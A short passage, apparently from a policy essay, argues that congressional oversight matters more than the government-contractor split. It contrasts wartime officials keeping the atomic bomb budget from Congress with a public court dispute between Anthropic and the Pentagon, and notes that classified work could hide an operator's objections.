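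The GOCO record suggests that oversight by a third party, such as Congress, matters more than how control is divided between the government and the contractor. The law on the annual weapons assessment requires the laboratory directors' reports to reach Congress unchanged. Wartime officials instead tried to keep Congress out. Bush advised Roosevelt that defending the bomb's budget before a congressional committee would ruin its secrecy, and officials turned away members of Congress who tried to investigate. Eventually a small group of politicians learned enough to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

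Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took place largely in public, and because Anthropic sued, Judge Lin could read what officials had written to the company. An operator whose only customer was the government would have less reason to go to court, and if the work were classified, the public might not find out that the operator had objected.
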